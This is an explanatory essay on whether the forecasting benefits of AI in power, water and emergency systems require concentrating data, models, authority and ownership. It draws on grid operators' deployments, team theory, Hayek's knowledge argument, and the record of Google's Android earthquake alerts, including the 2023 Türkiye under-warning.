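# Predictive benefit and concentration of control when AI systems manage critical infrastructure

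## What is concentrated when AI runs critical infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure endangers life or basic services, such as power, water, transport, communications and emergency services. Their operators have long used software to forecast demand and catch faults, and they now give a growing share of that work to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system with data from a whole grid or country can often detect a threat earlier than separate local systems can. The predictive benefit is the harm avoided through earlier or more accurate detection. Pooling data also tends to concentrate control, which means that data, models, decisions or ownership gather in a few hands or systems. One error, attack or abuse can then reach everyone who depends on them.

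Whether the predictive benefit of AI has to come with concentrated control depends on what exactly is concentrated, although people often argue as if the two were inseparable. Knowing how engineers run a waterworks or a power grid helps to show what that is.

### From the sensor to the head office

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, as opposed to office computing such as payroll. It opens the gates of a dam, doses chemicals in a treatment plant and changes traffic lights, so a mistake in OT can injure people.

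In supervisory control, engineers put a small computer next to equipment such as a pump to regulate it second by second and keep it within set limits. A central program, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects readings from many of these computers, displays them to an operator and sends the operator's commands back. The operator watches from the centre, changes targets and steps in when something looks wrong.

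Engineers commonly describe the layers with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies matched AI uses to its levels in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025):

| Level | What sits there | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
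| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Readings from the devices train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small pre-trained model flags odd readings on the spot |
| 2 | Control software for one process or line, including SCADA and operator screens | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
| 3 | Systems for a whole site or region, including databases of past readings | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
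| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | A language model speeds up office work; other models search office and plant data together for intruders |

Most of the AI used at levels 0 to 3 is predictive machine learning. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are used mostly at levels 4 and 5.

In this picture, data flow up and commands flow down, which matters for concentration. A model at level 1 receives data from one pump and can damage only that pump. A model at level 3 can compare hundreds of pumps, which gives it its advantage. It can also damage hundreds of them, but only if somebody has connected its output to the controllers below.

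### The ladder from forecasting to acting alone

When a power line is heading for an overload, a forecasting system estimates how much current the line will carry at six in the evening. An alerting system warns the operator that this will exceed the line's limit. A recommending system proposes a remedy, such as raising output at one power plant and lowering it at another. A system that acts with approval prepares the instruction and sends it once the operator agrees, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop. A system that acts alone sends the instruction without waiting for approval, and people review the results afterwards or keep an override, the power to reject or reverse the decision.

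Decision authority is the power to turn a prediction into an action, such as opening a breaker (the switch that cuts off a line) or sending an alert. A system that can issue public warnings without human approval belongs on the top rung of the ladder, even though it moves no machinery, because sending an alert to a million phones is itself an action. An alert to a control room only informs someone else's decision.

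How much of a decision has to be automated depends partly on how much time people have to make it. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, uses the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. In an invented example, an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a power plant needs 12 minutes to change its output, so the operator has 8 minutes to understand the alarm, compare remedies and commit to one. If a forecast had flagged the overload two hours ahead, the operator would have had 108 minutes. Better prediction can therefore reduce the need for automation by giving people more time to decide. It helps less where decisions are constant, as they are for a grid operator, the body that balances electricity supply and demand over an area in real time.

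### What operators have deployed by 2026

Most of the systems that operators have publicly described are on the first three rungs, and forecasting is the oldest use. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, infrastructure companies have relied on AI for many years to make predictions and spot anomalies, while their use of generative AI is more recent. In electricity, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes models that forecast which transformers will overload in a heat wave or which branches will threaten lines in a storm. Pacific Gas & Electric in California used such outage predictions to prepare its crews before a storm in March 2025. Austin Energy in Texas announced in 2024 that its AI system for detecting wildfires, which is one rung above forecasting, was fully in service.

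Control rooms have lately been most active with tools that recommend actions. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a tool called GridOptions that proposes ways to relieve congested lines. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis that drew on observation in TenneT's control room, found that such tools still only assist, with advice going one way, from the tool to the operator. NESO, the British system operator, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly developed, working tools for rerouting power through the grid. It found that basic versions that support control rooms cut costs by up to $100 million, and it treats full automation as something further investment would achieve.

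In 2025, California's grid operator piloted a language model to help staff review requests to take power lines and plants out of service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, writing for the operator in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, explain that staff must check a large volume of these requests and that one wrong entry can cause trouble in real time. The pilot used the model to flag anomalies and suggest next steps, while operators kept final authority. Khuhro, writing for the vendor in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, says the system is now in production and analyses more than 500 requests a night, but the operator's own account covers only the pilot. Even the pilot brought a language model closer to grid operations than the typical division of labour in CISA's table would suggest.

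The clearest case of a system that acts alone is an in-house AI tool at Swissgrid, the Swiss national grid operator. When generation and consumption diverge, Swissgrid has to buy balancing energy within a short time, and its staff often lacked the time to analyse all the data they had. The tool predicts the coming imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without operator approval (Swissgrid, 2026). It began as an adviser, but the control room hardly used it, partly because using it took too long. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate and then, between January and May 2025, changed the tool to act automatically. Operators now check the results regularly. The automated task is narrow, and Swissgrid's account includes no figures on savings or errors. Even so, Swissgrid transferred decision authority from its operators to the tool, and did so because the tool had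 worked badly as an adviser.

Entergy Louisiana is a second possible example, but it is harder to classify. According to Stewart and colleagues, its system uses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure and to reroute power or send out crews. It reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption, or about 90 minutes per outage. These totals do not separate outages prevented by automatic rerouting from those prevented by crews acting on a forecast, such as by replacing a transformer in time. Stewart and colleagues find that, in general, the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous control.

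Transport is further behind, at least in the control rooms that Mussi and colleagues studied with railway and air traffic organisations. Skilled staff reschedule trains after a disruption. Railways are exploring two designs. In one, the system reschedules trains by itself while supervisors adjust its priorities. In the other, staff and an AI assistant check each other's proposals. In air traffic, supervisors alone decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace, and they have no integrated tool to advise them.

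Public warning is the most automated part of emergency services. Some earthquake alerts go to phones without human involvement, because the shaking may be seconds away. Utilities also use AI to draft outage notices for customers, and a false notice during a blackout can cause panic.

Water is the sector with the least public information about AI use, and regulators have only begun to request it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The utilities must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). In October Connecticut's attorney general asked for a similar review. He knew that utilities in his state used AI, but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's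 *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The utilities themselves may not know much more. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most of them "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Any statement about how much infrastructure AI runs in 2026, including the placements above, therefore depends on what operators have chosen to publish.

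### Data, model, authority, owner

"Centralised AI" can mean at least four things. Data are concentrated when readings from many places flow into one store. A model is concentrated when many places rely on the same learned rules, even if each runs its own copy. Decision authority is concentrated when one person, office or program can act on the whole system. Ownership or supply is concentrated when one body owns the system, or when many operators buy from the same vendor.

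One kind of concentration can occur without the others. VDE (2026), Germany's electrical engineering association, describes a German assistant called GridCompanion that runs entirely on the grid operator's own computers and does not intervene in the grid, so both data and authority stay where they were. Itron, a maker of smart meters, is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Models can then run on the meter itself, with less need for central computing. This spreads the computation widely, but all those devices still depend on the same platform.

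Supply can become concentrated without anybody planning it. Stewart and colleagues note that large utilities can build and test their own tools, while small ones usually buy theirs and often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed. A hundred small utilities may each make a sensible purchase and end up with the same software. This wide reliance on one program, model or supplier is called a monoculture, and it makes common-cause failure more likely, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate systems at once. One partial remedy is a supplier closer to its customers. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, built a private generative AI platform and offers it to other rural electric cooperatives, though they would still share one product.

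Three familiar systems show how differently the four can combine:

- Google's Android Earthquake Alerts gathers readings from phones in many countries, and one company owns the model and the power to send the warning, but each person who receives it decides what to do.
- A cloud-updated security agent, such as the CrowdStrike software whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024, concentrates data, model and supply in one vendor, while each customer keeps the authority to run its own plant or hospital.
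- A grid control room concentrates data and decision authority for one area, but its models may come from several vendors or its own staff, and the neighbouring area has a different operator.

Most of the predictive benefit comes from shared data and shared models, because a forecast's accuracy depends on what the model has seen and learned, not on who owns the computer or who may open the breaker. Many of the dangers come from shared authority, shared software and a single owner. A wrong command can cover the whole area, a bad update can reach every site at once, and a company or ministry can cut off a user or look into the data. If these were the only considerations, operators could simply pool the predictions, leave the decisions local and buy from several suppliers.

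However, the benefit of prediction cannot be fully separated from the concentration of control. A shared model is shared software, so every site that uses it has the same blind spots. CISA warns that a central store of operational data helps an attacker plan. When a decision is needed before a person can respond, part of the benefit depends on letting the system act.

Leaving the decisions with many operators is not enough either. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations of a power grid in which researchers gave AI to a growing number of grid operators. The performance of the whole grid began to decline because operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, which those without it struggled to understand and respond to. Authority was divided among many operators in the simulated grid, but their unequal access to AI caused the decline.

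## Why can one predictor with all the data beat many with part of it?

A predictor that receives data from every site can average out random errors, learn from events that are too rare for any one site to learn from alone, detect a disturbance at one site before it reaches others, and help operators coordinate their responses. These benefits differ in size and in how much centralisation they require. Only coordination is a reason to centralise decisions as well as data.

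### Averaging out random errors

Suppose that n sensors measure the same wind speed. Each makes random errors with variance σ², which is the average squared error if the errors average zero. Any two errors have a correlation ρ, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always move together. To get the variance of the average reading, add up the n variances (σ² each) and the n(n − 1) covariances (ρσ² each), then divide by n²:

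[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With 100 sensors and ρ = 0, the variance falls to 0.01σ², so the typical error is a tenth of a single sensor's. With ρ = 0.3, the variance falls only to about 0.31σ², and the typical error is 55% of a single sensor's. The first ten sensors bring the variance down to 0.37σ², and the next ninety remove only another 0.06σ². Adding more sensors can never bring it below 0.3σ². Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, make the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Here, 100 correlated sensors are equivalent to just over three independent ones.

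So pooling has diminishing returns, and they set in sooner when errors are more correlated. *Risk-Constrained Microgrid Reconfiguration Using Group Sparsity* (2013) treats errors in electricity demand forecasts as roughly uncorrelated across space, but warns that wind and solar errors may be correlated, especially between nearby sites. The approximation for demand probably fails in a heat wave, when one wrong temperature forecast throws off every demand forecast in the region. *Probabilistic Spatiotemporal Modeling of Day-Ahead Wind Power Generation with Input-Warped Gaussian Processes* (2024) examined wind forecast errors at 181 locations. The correlation between sites fell with distance and then levelled off, but it varied widely among pairs the same distance apart. A grid operator that already monitors one wind farm should therefore usually learn more from a distant farm than from a neighbouring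 one, though distance is a rough guide.

Averaging requires little centralisation, because each site can send a single forecast and keep its records on site. It helps only if the forecasts err in different ways. If every site runs the same model, the correlation between their errors, ρ, approaches 1 and the benefit disappears. Sharing a model can also cause common-cause failures, in which one flaw affects every site.

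### Learning from rare events

If a fault strikes each operator once in 20 years on average, fifty operators who pool their records will have about 25 examples after ten years. Any one of them has a 60% chance of having none in its own records, and without examples it can't train a model to recognise the fault's warning signs. The 25 examples are less useful for training if a single storm caused ten of them.

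Pooled records are useful only if they are comparable. Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026), in *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*, argue that a separate model for each machine is often unrealistic because failures are so few. But one refrigerator may record its compressor as on or off while another records the electric current. Their method converts all readings to a common format, marks which ones each machine actually supplied so that a missing reading is not treated as a zero, trains a common model and then adjusts it to each machine. They tested it on 27 simulated refrigerators, so the results are weak evidence about real transformers or pumps.

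Danish grid operators have logged cable failures in a national record since 1974, but operators often lack the failure data they need, according to *Data Enrichment Opportunities for Distribution Grid Cable Networks using Variational Autoencoders* (2025). The reports consistently give the date, the duration and the number of customers cut off, because reliability statistics require them. The location of the failure and the type of cable would help much more with prediction but are harder to get.

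River forecasting offers a direct measurement of what pooling adds. Ryd and Nearing (2025), in *Fine Flood Forecasts*, scored models of daily river flow on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow:

| Training data | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| The one river basin | 0.358 | 0.541 |
| 6,375 basins worldwide | 0.473 | 0.583 |
| 6,375 basins, then further training on the one basin | 0.541 | 0.625 |

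The tests covered 159 basins (147 for the single-basin models). The mean rose much more than the median, which suggests that pooling improved the worst local forecasts more than the typical one. Hydrologists traditionally got their best forecasts by calibrating a model to each basin, and the last row partly supports that approach. Local training added more than half as much to the mean as pooling had, although it made forecasts worse in 14% of basins. Local training also lets a national agency use data it does not want to share, since the agency can download the global model and finish the training itself. With federated learning, many sites can even train one model together without exchanging raw data.

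The number of basins needed seems to depend on the model. *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS* (2019) found that adding basins kept improving forecasts even when the training set already had hundreds. In *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025), however, one method's uncertainty rose substantially only when fewer than 10 of 87 basins had gauges. That method combines several river models and learns how much weight to give each in a given landscape. It probably needs fewer examples because it has less to learn from scratch. A neural network in the same comparison still performed worse than this method with 70 basins.

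### Detecting a disturbance before it arrives

Suppose a weather front moving east at 40 kilometres an hour reaches a wind farm 60 kilometres west of another. The first farm's output changes 90 minutes before the second's. The second farm could not get this warning from its own wind gauges, however good they were. Correlation between sites limits the value of averaging, but here it makes the forecast possible, because an unexpected change in output at one farm predicts one at the next.

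In *Benefits of spatio-temporal modelling for short term wind power forecasting*, Lenzi, Steinsland and Pinson (2017) forecast wind power 15 minutes to 5 hours ahead. They improved their forecasts of total output by using correlations among wind farms in space and time. Their result does not separate the benefit of detecting moving weather early from the other benefits of shared data, so it is unclear how much early detection contributed.

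Early detection is also possible without a central store, since the eastern farm could get a live feed from the western one. But weather comes from every direction, and once each farm needs feeds from all its neighbours, a shared store is likely to be simpler.

### Coordinating responses

Better forecasts can make operators coordinate worse. If two neighbouring grid operators forecast the same shortage and each starts a reserve plant to cover all of it, they end up with too much power. Each chose sensibly given what it knew, but neither knew what the other would do. The price of anarchy measures how much a system loses when everyone chooses separately.

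Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, explain why a centre helps. If 50 sites all communicate directly, they need 50 × 49 = 2,450 one-way links, but if they all go through a hub they need only 50 connections. In their economic model, λ is the factor by which a local manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs all the assets together, and α is the share of that effort's value, before the coordination gain, that the manager could realise alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more than local ownership if

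λ > 1 + 3α

If managers can achieve nothing alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough for the guarantee to hold. If they can achieve half (α = 0.5), the guarantee requires coordination to multiply the value of their effort by more than 2.5. Headquarters can still do better below that threshold. A transmission line is nearly useless without the rest of the grid, so its α is low, while a town waterworks can do much of its job by itself. The model is about who should own assets, though, and operators can coordinate some things by agreeing on a plan while each keeps its own equipment.

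### When more information cannot hurt

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a general theory of such problems in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958) and later work. They define a team as a group whose members share one goal but have different information. Each member follows a rule for choosing an action based on their information, and the analyst looks for the set of rules with the best expected result.

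When information is free and well used, more of it cannot lower the best attainable expected result. Write I for what the team knows, I′ for the same information plus something extra, s for the true state of the world, δ for the decision rules and u for the result. Then

max over δ of E[u(δ(I′), s)] ≥ max over δ of E[u(δ(I), s)]

A team with more information can ignore the extra information and do what it would have done without it. In *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) give this argument for a single decision maker. One predictor with all the data can therefore, in principle, match any collection of local predictors by copying them.

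The advantage of having all the data can be small. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) describes a network of computers with limited communication, in which one computer, the centre, divides a scarce resource among many enterprises. The centre announces a price, and each enterprise replies with the quantity it wants. This one exchange did exactly as well as sending the centre full details of every enterprise. As the number of enterprises grew, the percentage loss compared with sharing all information with everyone went to zero. This suggests that a centre may need little data to coordinate well. But the result assumes a quadratic form of production and local conditions that vary independently, and a storm that hits every site at once breaks the second assumption.

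The theorem itself is sound. The trouble is that its conditions often fail in practice.

Data take time to collect, and the situation may have changed by the time they arrive. *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) proves for simple networks that, if delays grow fast enough with the number of links, a controller that uses data only from its nearest neighbours can beat one connected to everyone. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) reports that using all the measurements is best if the delay stays constant however many the system uses. Delay matters little for a forecast of tomorrow's demand, but a great deal for equipment that has to react in milliseconds.

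Groves and Radner expected that a complete exchange of information in a complex system would probably not be worthwhile once the resources needed for observation, communication and computation were counted. Using the information well also takes a lot of computation. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that finding the best rules for a team is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Engineers can make the search easier by compressing measurements to what the decision needs.

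Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, pooled public data on weather and power outages from 13 states on the US East Coast. When they chose test cases at random, their models explained about 45% of the variation in the share of customers without power. That result was misleadingly good because the training data included neighbouring counties on the same day. When they held back a whole state, the models often did worse than a baseline that always predicted the average of the outages being tested. When they held back a whole event, the models beat the baseline consistently only for hurricanes. The baseline was demanding, because no real forecaster would know that average in advance. Still, a utility should not assume that a model trained on other states will work in its own.

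The same study shows why ignoring extra information is harder than the theorem implies. Essus and colleagues also tried inputs from a large AI model of global weather, with 2,560 numbers for each location and time, and predictions for unseen hurricanes got worse. The training data included only 28 days of major outages, probably too few for the outage model to learn which numbers to ignore. The researchers think utilities with detailed private records may be able to build accurate models for their own territories, and note that utilities have little incentive to publish those records. One predictor with all the public data may therefore be less accurate than a local one with a utility's detailed private records.

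**Strategic reporting.** After a storm, a regional manager who wants more repair crews has a reason to exaggerate the damage. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek modelled a company whose self-interested managers know their local conditions and can distort their reports. A greater need for coordination made managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters. As a result, leaving decisions to the managers could work better than centralizing them, even when coordination was extremely important. Payment rules can help. Groves and Radner mention a proof that suitable definitions of profit would lead managers to follow the team's rules. Automatic sensors can avoid the need to rely on managers' reports, but the people who install and maintain the sensors still have careers to protect.

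Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel point out that when people have different goals, more information can hurt some or all of them, because others change their behaviour in response. One exception is a contest between two teams with exactly opposed goals, a simplified picture of defenders and attackers. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) proves that extra information cannot hurt the team that receives it in such a contest.

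### Hayek's objection and the reply

Arguing against central economic planning, the economist Hayek (1945) doubted in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central authority could ever have all the relevant information. Much useful knowledge, he wrote, concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. A central authority has to work with statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. Local knowledge also goes out of date, so whoever has it must use it promptly. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) likewise reads the argument as being about how fast someone can react, as well as how much information they can collect. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

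In a power company, Hayek's "person on the spot" might be a line worker who knows that floodwater has covered the only road to a substation. Hayek thought this person also needs information about the wider system, which prices provide in a market. A shared forecast could give a local operator similar information, so his argument counts much more against centralising decisions than against pooling predictions.

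Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that much of what Hayek thought could not travel now does. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers could see what each shop was selling. Machine learning goes further by extracting know-how that experts cannot put into words from recordings of how they work. AI also lets a centre process more of what it collects. In a version of their model with N similar local managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their operations, central ownership is certain to be better if

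λ > (N/K)[1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For 50 managers with α = 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of their effort by about 6 if headquarters can process 10 operations, but by only about 1.2 if it can process all 50.

Other economists dispute this. *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence* argues that AI does not solve Hayek's knowledge problem for either states or firms. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI can move knowledge to headquarters but points out that it can also move headquarters' expertise outward. A small restaurant with good AI could forecast demand in ways that once required a large company. A small water utility might gain independence in the same way.

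The reply to Hayek is strongest for physical quantities that people have chosen to measure, like voltage, water level and wind speed. But old equipment often has few sensors, and agencies and companies don't share all their data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people still have an advantage in physical skill and in reading other people, and that unusual preferences are hard to predict. They add that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, which include emergencies, because fast reactions to local information matter most then.

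Very rare events also remain hard to predict, even with pooled data. If a fault strikes each operator once in 1,000 years, fifty operators who share everything will see it about once in 20 years, so together they have as little data on it as a single operator has on a fault that strikes it every 20 years. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to get better at learning from a few examples, which would help more with faults that have happened once or twice than with those that have never happened anywhere.

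## How well do central warning systems work for earthquakes, floods and storms?

Even a whole country has few records of large earthquakes. Seismologists cannot predict one days ahead, but a network that detects the first tremors near the source can warn people further away before strong shaking reaches them. The largest such network is Android Earthquake Alerts, which Google runs using readings from ordinary phones. About 250 million people had access to earthquake early warning in 2019. By 2025 the number had risen to 2.5 billion, largely because of the Android system, according to the Google engineer Stogaitis (2025) in *Android Earthquake Alerts*.

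### From a shaking phone to an alert

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. Primary waves travel at about 6 kilometres a second and do little damage. Secondary waves travel about half as fast and cause most of the shaking. An internet message travels faster than both, so an alert can arrive before the shaking does. If the first alert goes out 6 seconds after the earthquake begins, secondary waves moving at 3.3 kilometres a second have already covered 20 kilometres, so people within that distance get no warning. A town 100 kilometres away gets about 24 seconds. Faster detection shrinks the zone that gets no warning, where the shaking is usually worst, but cannot remove it.

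Smartphones contain an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen when the owner turns the phone. While an Android phone is charging and lying still, its software monitors this sensor and, if it detects a sudden change, sends the readings and an approximate location to a Google server. A single phone may only have slid off a table, so the server checks whether an earthquake at a particular place and time would explain the pattern across many phones. Thunder can also shake many phones at once. Simon (2026), in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela*, explains that the team distinguished thunder from earthquakes by how the waves spread.

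Once an earthquake fits the pattern well enough, the server estimates its magnitude (its size at the source) and the intensity of the shaking it will cause in each area. Seismologists rate intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale, which runs from 1 to 12. The system sends no alert below magnitude 4.5. At 4.5 or above, areas with a predicted intensity of 3 or 4 (weak or light shaking) get a "Be Aware" alert, an ordinary notification that follows the phone's Do Not Disturb setting. Areas with a predicted 5 or more get a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm whatever the phone's settings. Google's *Android early earthquake warnings* describes a middle level, "Be Ready", which Google has since added.

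Magnitude is the hardest thing to estimate, because the fault may still be breaking when the first alert has to go out. Waiting gives a better estimate but less warning. The server therefore alerts an area early, updates the estimate as more phones detect shaking, and widens the area if the estimate rises. Stogaitis reports that the median error of the first estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 magnitude units over three years. One unit corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so an error of 0.25 still misjudges the energy by a factor of about 2.4.

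Google's earthquake alert system sends alerts without human approval. According to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*, the system still relied on conventional signal-processing rules in 2025, and Google was only then adding AI forecasting models. Its record up to that point is therefore evidence about centralised detection more than about AI.

### How often the alert comes in time

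Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* that the Android system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years. About 60 a month were strong enough for alerts, and phones in 98 countries received about 18 million alerts a month. Of the recipients who gave feedback, 85% said they had felt shaking. Only 36% got the alert before the shaking, while 28% got it during and 23% afterwards.

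The 85% suggests that most alerts went to places where the ground shook. It is weaker evidence that the alerts were useful, because people whose phones sounded too late would also report shaking. The feedback also leaves out everyone the system failed to alert. On 14 February 2025, Android phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro showed false alerts for earthquakes at sea that no seismic network had recorded, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025).

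*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates in more detail how the system performed in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, on 23 April 2025. The researchers, who all list an affiliation with Google, found that the system detected the earthquake 5.31 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million users. Within 30 kilometres of the epicentre, the point on the surface above the source, 560 phones detected the earthquake, while Türkiye's national network had two seismic stations. Phones along the coast picked up the waves before the stations did. Mousavi and colleagues expect that phones would rarely detect an earthquake before stations where few people live.

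For weak shaking, about 90% of the people in the area where the earthquake could be felt lived in places that got a timely alert, with a median warning of 56 seconds. But these figures are calculated for the whole population, including people without an Android phone.

The alerts for stronger shaking mostly failed. About 8 million people lived where the intensity reached 5 or more. Only about 117,000 of them could have received a Take Action alert, and it would have come 7 to 18 seconds after that level of shaking arrived. The server first estimated the magnitude at 4.83 and last estimated it at 6.04. The last estimate was less than 0.2 below the actual magnitude, but even that error made the Take Action area much too small.

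Most of these people had already received a Be Aware alert, which was useful at 12:49 in the afternoon. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that it would have woken few of them at night. Stogaitis had earlier described the same earthquake more favourably, saying that people who experienced moderate to strong shaking had up to 20 seconds of warning. Both accounts can be true if he counted the Be Aware alerts.

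### The failure in Türkiye

Google's earthquake alert system was running in Türkiye on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck the south-east at 04:17. Another large earthquake followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died, many of them in buildings that collapsed while they slept. About 10 million people within 158 kilometres of the first epicentre could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, according to BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. The system sent 469 Take Action alerts. About half a million people received a Be Aware alert, which could not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting.

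The server had estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. The system underestimated the second earthquake too, and sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under 4 million Be Aware alerts.

Google later identified three causes, according to The Decoder. The software analysed too short a stretch of data to capture the earthquake's full strength. Too many phones sent unreliable readings, for example because someone had moved or dropped them. The weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, which disturbed the accelerometers that the server depended on.

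The vibration caused correlated errors, because the system's own alerts shook many phones at about the same time. Adding more phones of the same kind would not have solved this. A related problem may have occurred after the 2025 Marmara earthquake. About two minutes after the main shock, the server estimated an aftershock at magnitude 4.13 and sent no alert, while other agencies put it between 4.7 and 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people handling their phones after the first alert may have been one reason.

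Google changed the algorithm and simulated the first 2023 earthquake again. The revised system generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. This suggests that the software caused the failure, not a shortage of phones. It is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in the next large earthquake, because the engineers who revised the software already knew what it should have detected in this one.

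The public did not learn any of this for almost two and a half years. In 2023 BBC reporters spoke to hundreds of people in three cities in the earthquake zone but found nobody who had received a warning before the first earthquake, according to PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*. Google told the BBC that the system had "performed well" and maintained that its alert had gone to millions of people before that earthquake. Its product lead, Micah Berman, said "We are confident that this system fired and sent alerts", as IntelliNews reported, but the company gave the BBC no evidence that many people had received them.

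According to Google's later figures, the first earthquake set off only about half a million alerts, and the second set off millions. Stogaitis and colleagues at Google acknowledged the limits of the detection algorithms in their July 2025 paper. Until then, outsiders had no delivery records and could check the company's claim only by asking survivors one at a time.

In response to the criticism, Google told the BBC that every earthquake warning system has trouble tuning its algorithms for large magnitudes, which is fair. Google also says that its service supplements national systems and does not replace them. That is less convincing, because Simon counts only seven countries with government-run systems that can issue such alerts, so most of the 98 countries have no national system to supplement. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network in the United States, also told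 the BBC he was worried that some governments might decide not to build a system because Google already has one.

### A second test in Venezuela

On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Venezuela, which has no national warning system. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake followed about 39 seconds later. Google's system alerted 11.4 million people, some up to two minutes before the shaking, and sent nearly 1.4 million Take Action alerts, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela’s quakes* (2026). The server treated the overlapping waves as one large event.

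The system performed far better than in 2023. These results are also better evidence than the simulation, because the engineers could not have tuned the software to these earthquakes in advance. However, the totals omit how many people should have received a Take Action alert, the figure needed to identify the failure in Türkiye. The Marmara results show that a system can alert millions of people and still send its strongest warning to very few of those who need it.

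### A public network for comparison

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, covers California, Oregon and Washington with 1,675 dedicated seismic sensors. It publishes reports on individual earthquakes. For a magnitude 5.7 earthquake in Nevada in December 2024, the report by ShakeAlert (2024) gives a first magnitude estimate of exactly 5.7 and a location error of about 5 kilometres. The first message went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, which is similar to two of Android's times:

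| Earthquake | System | First alert, seconds after the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2024, magnitude 5.7 | ShakeAlert | 16.3 |
| Nepal, 2023, magnitude 5.7 | Android | 15.6 |
| Philippines, 2023, magnitude 6.7 | Android | 18.3 |
| Marmara, 2025, magnitude 6.2 | Android | 5.7 (Mousavi and colleagues) or 8.0 (Stogaitis) |

Four earthquakes are too few to show which method is faster. The distance from the source to the nearest sensors probably matters more than the type of sensor. The Nevada earthquake was outside the three states that ShakeAlert serves, and the Sea of Marmara earthquake was close to a crowded coast.

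ShakeAlert sent 41 public alerts between October 2019 and September 2023 but also missed 12 earthquakes, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*. ShakeAlert put seven of the 12 in the wrong place and underestimated the magnitude of the other five, partly because some were at the edge of the sensor network or beyond it. The 41 earthquakes that did trigger alerts caused only light shaking and little damage, so ShakeAlert's record in those years includes no earthquake comparable to the one in Türkiye. *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences* found in simulations that smaller earthquakes shortly before a large one, and close to it, can cause the system to miss the large one.

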